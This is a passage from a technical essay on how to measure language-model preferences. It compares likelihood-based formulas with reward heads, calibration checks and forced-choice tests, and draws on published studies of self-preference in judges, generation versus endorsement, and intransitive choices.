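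Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, implicit rewards have an accuracy of exactly 50% on unseen tokens if training leaves the network's internal representations unchanged and each tie counts as half right. The difference between two one-token log-likelihoods is the difference between their logits, so training on "tea" over "coffee" changes only the logits of those two tokens. The logits of "juice" and "water" don't change, so their implicit rewards remain tied however long training lasts. A reward head can rank "juice" and "water" correctly if the internal representations separate good answers from bad ones.

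A similar pattern appeared in more realistic tests with six models of up to 8 billion parameters. After training on general chat, reward heads were usually more accurate than implicit rewards, which are computed from likelihoods, on new responses of the same kind and on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, which the training had not covered, implicit rewards did as well or better. Implicit rewards therefore don't always generalise worse, but they are a poor guide when a response is reworded without changing its meaning.

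### Order and calibration

Even perfect ranking accuracy would leave the size of the preference probability untested. Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee:

| Formula | Preference probability for tea | Correct order? | Distance from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised likelihood ratio | 0.20 | No | 0.40 |
| Length-normalised ratio | 0.70 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Total likelihood of all wordings | 0.75 | Yes | 0.15 |
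| DPO formula, β = 1 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.20 |
| DPO formula, β = 0.1 | 0.53 | Yes | 0.07 |

The last four all have perfect ranking accuracy, although their probabilities range from 0.53 to 0.80. To tell them apart, we need to test calibration. A formula is calibrated if, among pairs where it gives one output a probability of 0.80, people choose that output 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

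Li's results show that how accurately a model orders responses is only loosely connected to the size of the differences between their likelihoods. Putting the prompts into Qwen's chat format raised the largest tuned model's accuracy only from 77.1% to 77.8%, but it almost doubled the average difference between the length-normalised log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses, from 0.35 to 0.69. For a pair with the average difference, the length-normalised ratio would rise from 0.59 to 0.67.

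A very low ranking accuracy can rule out calibration. A formula always gives the output it favours a probability of at least 0.5, so if it is calibrated, people must choose that output at least half the time. Raw likelihoods matched only about 24% of the labels in the Stanford Human Preferences test pairs, so neither the plain ratio nor the power formula, with any β, can be calibrated on those pairs. On AlpacaFarm, length-normalised likelihoods matched only 53% to 54% of the labels, so the length-normalised ratio could be calibrated there only if most of its preference probabilities were close to 0.5.

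None of these studies compares a formula's preference probabilities with the shares of people who chose each response. Chen and colleagues had individual raters' votes for AlpacaFarm, but used them to calculate the ideal accuracy. They note that most datasets have only one rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice. One vote per pair is enough to check calibration on average. For example, one could group all the pairs with a preference probability near 0.80 and count how often people chose the response with the higher probability.

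Checking individual pairs takes many more raters. If 60% of all people prefer tea, a panel of four will split evenly about 35% of the time and favour coffee about 18% of the time. With about a hundred raters, the share who choose tea will typically be within five percentage points of 60%.

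## Tests against what the model itself chooses

Measuring people's preference probabilities takes many raters, but we can ask a language model the same question as often as we like. We can therefore measure how often a model picks coffee over tea and compare the result with the preference probability calculated from its likelihoods.

### How to elicit a forced choice

In the simplest forced choice, the model reads two options and names one. Its answer can depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, their labels and the wording of the question. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, varied all three. They gave seven open models every pair from a list of 50 items and asked, for example, which of two jokes was funnier. They labelled the options with randomly chosen letters and presented each pair in both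 orders and under four versions of the instructions, two of which gave the model a role such as professional comedian. They sampled several answers in each of these eight conditions and discarded any that named neither option.

Suppose a model picks coffee 90% of the time when coffee comes first and 50% of the time when tea does. Averaging the two rates gives a preference probability of 0.70, while averaging their log-odds gives odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75. Correcting for order therefore requires a small assumption about how position and preference combine. A model that always picked the first option would get 0.50, the same as an indifferent model, which is a good reason to report the two orders separately.

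Researchers can also read the probabilities of the labels instead of sampling. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models to explain which of two responses was better and then give a verdict of A, B or C, where C meant a tie. They divided the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B, and averaged the results over both orders of the responses. This is the normalised likelihood ratio applied to labels instead of responses. As with "Yes" and "No" answers, the choice axiom matters little because the labels take up most of the probability.

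### Producing an answer and endorsing it

A related test asks the model about one answer at a time. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compared the log-odds that a model produces an answer with the log-odds that it says "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. For answers of several tokens, they used only the first token's probability. The correlations for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, were:

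| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Incorrect answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category ("A poodle is a kind of…") | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Finding a synonym that fits a sentence | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | | 0.06 | |
| Answering trivia questions | | 0.19 | |

The correlations in the first column are higher partly because correct answers tend to get both a higher likelihood and more endorsement than wrong ones. This is enough to produce a correlation even if the two scores are unrelated among correct answers and among wrong ones. Among correct trivia answers, likelihood accounts for only about 4% of the variation in endorsement.

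The model's answers did not always match its likelihoods. It agreed that poodles are mammals, although "mammal" had a fairly low likelihood as a way to finish the sentence about poodles. "Fruit" was its most likely way to finish a similar sentence about olives, yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The correlation also varied with the wording of the questions. It was 0.78, 0.68 and 0.54 with three other pairs of prompts for the category task.

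These results are only indirect evidence about preference probabilities. A model can endorse both coffee and tea when asked about each in a yes-or-no question, so it never has to choose between them. If it endorsed coffee with probability 0.95 and tea with probability 0.90, the odds would be 19 and 9. Using these odds as strengths in the Bradley-Terry model would give coffee a preference probability of 0.68, but that would be another formula with its own assumption. The correlations also pool answers to many prompts, whereas a preference probability compares two answers to the same prompt.

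Training can make the two scores agree more closely. The paper's method, RankAlign, trains the model to endorse more strongly whichever of two answers it is more likely to produce. This raised the correlation between the scores from 0.76 to 0.94 for categories and from 0.58 to 0.77 for synonyms. But on the synonym task, the accuracy of using the model's likelihoods to separate right answers from wrong ones fell from 78% to 51%. Agreement between the scores is not enough to show that either is a good measure of what the model knows or prefers.

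### Correcting for how common an answer is

Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in their work on validator-to-generator alignment, argue that the two scores shouldn't agree without a correction. A model can be right to endorse two answers equally but write one more often, as with "heart attack" and its rarer synonym. Similarly, helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but we wouldn't expect a model asked for an example to name them equally often.

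They derive the correction by imagining an agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong, unless someone asks for a wrong answer. Let c be the probability that the agent believes answer y is correct. Let s be the average chance that it gives y when asked for a correct answer, in the cases where it believes y is correct. Let s′ be the average chance that it gives y when asked for an incorrect answer, in the cases where it believes y is incorrect. Then

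p(y when asked for a correct answer) = c × s

p(y when asked for an incorrect answer) = (1 − c) × s′

Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives the odds of endorsing y:

c / (1 − c) = [p(y when asked for a correct answer) / p(y when asked for an incorrect answer)] × (s′ / s)

If s and s′ are equal, the odds of endorsement are the ratio of the two likelihoods. Suppose a model prompted for a noble gas outputs "Helium" with probability 0.30 and "Oganesson" with probability 0.002. Prompted for a wrong answer instead, it outputs them with probabilities 0.003 and 0.00002. The ratio is 100 for each gas, so the model should endorse each with probability 0.99. But the normalised likelihood ratio would give helium a preference probability of 0.99 over oganesson.

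The terms s and s′ are unlikely to be equal, because most questions have far more wrong answers than right ones, so each wrong answer gets a smaller share. This matters little if s′/s is about the same for every answer to a question, because the ratio then cancels when we compare two answers. A bigger problem is that developers rarely train models to give wrong answers on request, so the likelihoods in the denominator may be unreliable. Rodriguez and colleagues also tried pointwise mutual information as a substitute that needs less computation.

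The paper's training method, FLORA, trains the model so that its corrected likelihoods rank answers in the same order as its endorsements do. On tests of instruction following and programming, it raised the correlation between the two scores by up to 27 percentage points more than the best earlier method. This suggests that word frequency causes part of the mismatch, but we can't tell from a gain in training how much of the mismatch in an ordinary model comes from frequency.

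The correction is designed for questions with right and wrong answers. Coffee and green tea are both acceptable suggestions, so a model should endorse both. Even if its corrected likelihoods agreed perfectly with its endorsements, that agreement would not show which drink the model would pick.

### Judges that favour likely text

Wataoka and colleagues had eight language models, all from 2023 or earlier, judge 33,000 pairs of responses that people had already compared. GPT-4 picked the response people preferred 94.5% of the time when that response was its own, but only 42.5% of the time when it was another model's.

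To find out why, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in the two responses' perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. They could do this only for the six open models, because GPT-4's perplexities were unavailable. Most of these judges chose the response with lower perplexity more often. Four of the six showed this tendency more strongly than people did, as did the newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. At a given difference in perplexity, four of the six open judges treated their own responses much like those of other models. Much of a model's apparent favouritism towards its own writing may therefore be a preference for text that is predictable to it.

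Perplexity averages over tokens, so these tests come closer to testing the length-normalised ratio than the plain one. "Coffee" has a perplexity of 5 and "A pot of green tea" about 2.2, so a judge that favoured low perplexity would tend to choose tea even though "Coffee" has four times the likelihood.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, measured the connection more directly. They took multiple-choice questions that translators had put into 14 languages and asked judges to pick between an English answer and one in another language, only one of which was correct. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, they compared the difference in log-probability between choosing the two options with the difference in log-perplexity between the options' texts. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so an option with lower perplexity tended to have a higher chance of being chosen.

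If the length-normalised ratio described these choices exactly, the correlation would be −1 whatever the value of β, because the log-odds of the choice would be proportional to the difference in log-perplexity. A correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 means that perplexity accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation. Some of the rest should come from the judge's knowledge of which answer is right, since it was asked to choose the right one. But Zhou and colleagues also found that, at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. The formula can't explain this effect, because it gives the same probability whenever the difference in perplexity is the same.

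### A share of 40% and a rate of 1.8%

Luce's formula extends the normalised likelihood ratio to longer menus by dividing each option's likelihood by the total for all the options. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, calculated these shares and also recorded what the models answered. They were studying whether a model could pass on a preference by choosing which of several nearly identical photographs another model trained on. They then asked the newly trained models 128 questions, such as which of eight listed animals they would choose to guard an imaginary castle. The figures below are for models whose training photographs came from a model that preferred the answer shown:

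| Model and answer | Average share of the likelihood of the eight options | Share of generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, camel | 40.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 4, owl | 19.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 4, oak | 27.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, oak | 54.5% | 89.6% |

Most of the mismatch could come from greedy decoding, which the models used to generate their answers and which always takes the most probable next token. If "camel" had a 40% share on every question and "whale" had 45%, sampling from these shares would often produce "camel", but greedy decoding could produce "whale" every time. An option with a modest lead can therefore win nearly every answer, as oak did.

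The two columns also count slightly different things. Kim and colleagues calculated the likelihoods of single lower-case spellings for the animals and trees, without the end token, but also counted capitalised answers. Qwen2.5-VL's answers were generated with a small penalty on repeated tokens, which the likelihoods left out. The 1.8% shows that the ratio can be badly wrong about the answers a user would see, and Kim and colleagues warn against reading the share as a forecast of them. Because of the differences in counting and sampling, however, the 1.8% doesn't refute the ratio as a description of sampling.

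The ratio was better at showing the direction in which training moved a model. Kim and colleagues report 21 comparisons between models trained on photographs chosen by a model with a certain favourite and models in a neutral control group. In all 21, the first group gave the favourite a higher share than the control group did. The favourite also appeared in more of the first group's generated answers in 17 comparisons, in equally many in three, and in fewer in one.

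Removing the list of options changed the results again. With the list, Qwen3-VL answered "owl" 39.1% of the time after training on the owl-preferring model's photographs, compared with 28.6% in the control group. When the prompt asked for an animal without listing any, the figures were 0.8% and 3.3%. The choice axiom allows "owl" to become much rarer when there are more animals to choose from, but the order of the two groups also reversed. That reversal may be chance, since there were only 40 of these questions.

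### When both options use the same words

Likelihoods have the best chance of measuring preference when the options differ in almost nothing except the feature being tested. "Salt and pepper" and "pepper and salt" contain the same words and mean the same thing, so differences in length, vocabulary and content mostly cancel. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 75 such pairs in each of eight languages in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*. They calculated the normalised likelihood ratio for the two orders and compared it with how often each order appears in large collections of text.

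The six models usually favoured the order that people use more, especially when one order was strongly conventional. They were less accurate about how much more common it was. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.076 from the text frequencies, where zero would be an exact match. With natural logarithms, 0.076 is about the divergence between preference probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65. Agreement was closest in Chinese and Japanese, partly because many pairs in those languages have a text frequency near 0 or 1, so a model that favours the more common order is also close on the strength of the preference.

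Text frequency is close to what models learn to predict, so this comparison should favour the ratio. Yang and colleagues' results support using likelihoods to find the conventional order. They did not ask the models to choose between the two orders, so the results don't show whether a model that writes "salt and pepper" 95% of the time would pick it in 95% of forced choices.

### One scale or several orderings

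Other choices can rule out a whole class of formulas, even without any likelihoods. If every option has a single score, and an increasing link function turns differences in score into preference probabilities, then the choices must obey strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if a beats b at least half the time, and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c at least as often as a beats b and as b beats c. The rule follows because a scores at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, so the gap between a and c is at least as large as the gap between a and b or between b and c.

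If a model's choices follow from a score for each drink, and it picks coffee over tea 80% of the time and tea over water 70% of the time, it must pick coffee over water at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would fall short by 20 percentage points, and no choice of scores, β or link function could reproduce all three rates.

Chawla and colleagues tested this rule on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In the dilemmas, the model had to say which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. To check whether the violations were just sampling noise, the researchers simulated choices from the best-fitting single scale and measured how much further the real choices departed from the rule than the simulated ones.

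The real choices departed further for every model and task, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. The average excess ranged from 0.02 to 9 percentage points. The smallest excesses mean little, because the test approximates each item's unknown score with its average win rate. That approximation is less likely to explain the larger excesses.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several latent orderings and draws one of them for each answer. Each ordering is consistent, but the mixture can form a cycle. Suppose a model uses these three equally often:

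- coffee, tea, water
- tea, water, coffee
- water, coffee, tea

Coffee beats tea two times in three, tea beats water two times in three, and water beats coffee two times in three. If the model's unprompted suggestions followed the same orderings, each drink would come first a third of the time. The three likelihoods would then be equal, so the normalised likelihood ratio would be 0.50 for every pair, instead of matching the choice rates of 0.67 or 0.33.

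The researchers tested the idea by fitting a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with some chance of choosing by a coin flip, and predicting the choices for pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. The effective number of orderings ranged from 1 to 4.9. Several orderings can reflect confusion as well as conflicting values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one.

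Multiple orderings may not fully explain why a single scale fails. For Gemma 4 31B, the test rejected a single scale on the moral dilemmas, but the fitted mixture used only one ordering. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish multiple orderings from noise that is correlated between comparisons.

These results still count against every formula that gives each output one score and applies one increasing link function, including the plain ratio, the power formula, length normalisation and the formula from direct preference optimisation. These formulas can be useful approximations where the violations are small, but adjusting β or the length correction won't remove the violations. The bounds from random rankings still hold, because a mixture of orderings is a distribution over rankings. In the example with three orderings, the bounds for coffee over tea are 0.33 and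 0.67, and the true value equals the upper bound.

### Is forced choice the better measure?

A forced choice measures a preference probability directly. It requires no assumption about menus, and an answer of "A" or "B" doesn't become less likely because the option it stands for is long or unusually worded. If a formula's prediction differs from the result of a carefully run forced choice, the forced choice is better evidence of what the model would pick.

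The result, however, depends on the question and the sampling temperature. A model may choose differently when asked which drink it prefers, which is healthier, or which it would recommend to a friend. If the label for coffee has four times the probability of the label for tea, the model picks coffee 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.7, and always under greedy decoding. The temperature, which the experimenter chooses, therefore acts much like the β in the power formula.

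Forcing a model to choose can also hide that it has no preference. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to decide hard moral questions, or say they are picking at random. A preference probability of 0.50 could come from indifference, from a habit of picking the first option, or from two strong preference orderings that conflict. Reporting results separately by wording and by the order of the options helps identify the habit, but distinguishing indifference from conflicting preference orderings also requires choices among other options.

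If a judge model stands in for people, favouring predictable text more than they do is a bias. But if we want to know what the model itself prefers, that tendency could be part of the answer.

Training can also affect a model's ability to recognise an answer differently from its ability to produce one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on sentences about 150 invented facts, such as which remedy cures a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recognition less than production. When the researchers replaced an answer with a new one, the models switched to producing the new answer but could go on endorsing both, so a test of production alone could miss that they still accepted the old one.

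Davidson and colleagues studied knowledge, and preferences may behave differently. But their results make it risky to assume that either production or endorsement directly reveals a single underlying state. Training also shapes how a model responds to forced choices, so we need to check those responses against its other behaviours before concluding that it wants something. Wang and colleagues take a step in that direction by requiring the model to carry out the task it picks. In the drinks example, we could let a model choose which drink to write a recipe for, and see whether it picks the same one it names when asked for its preference.
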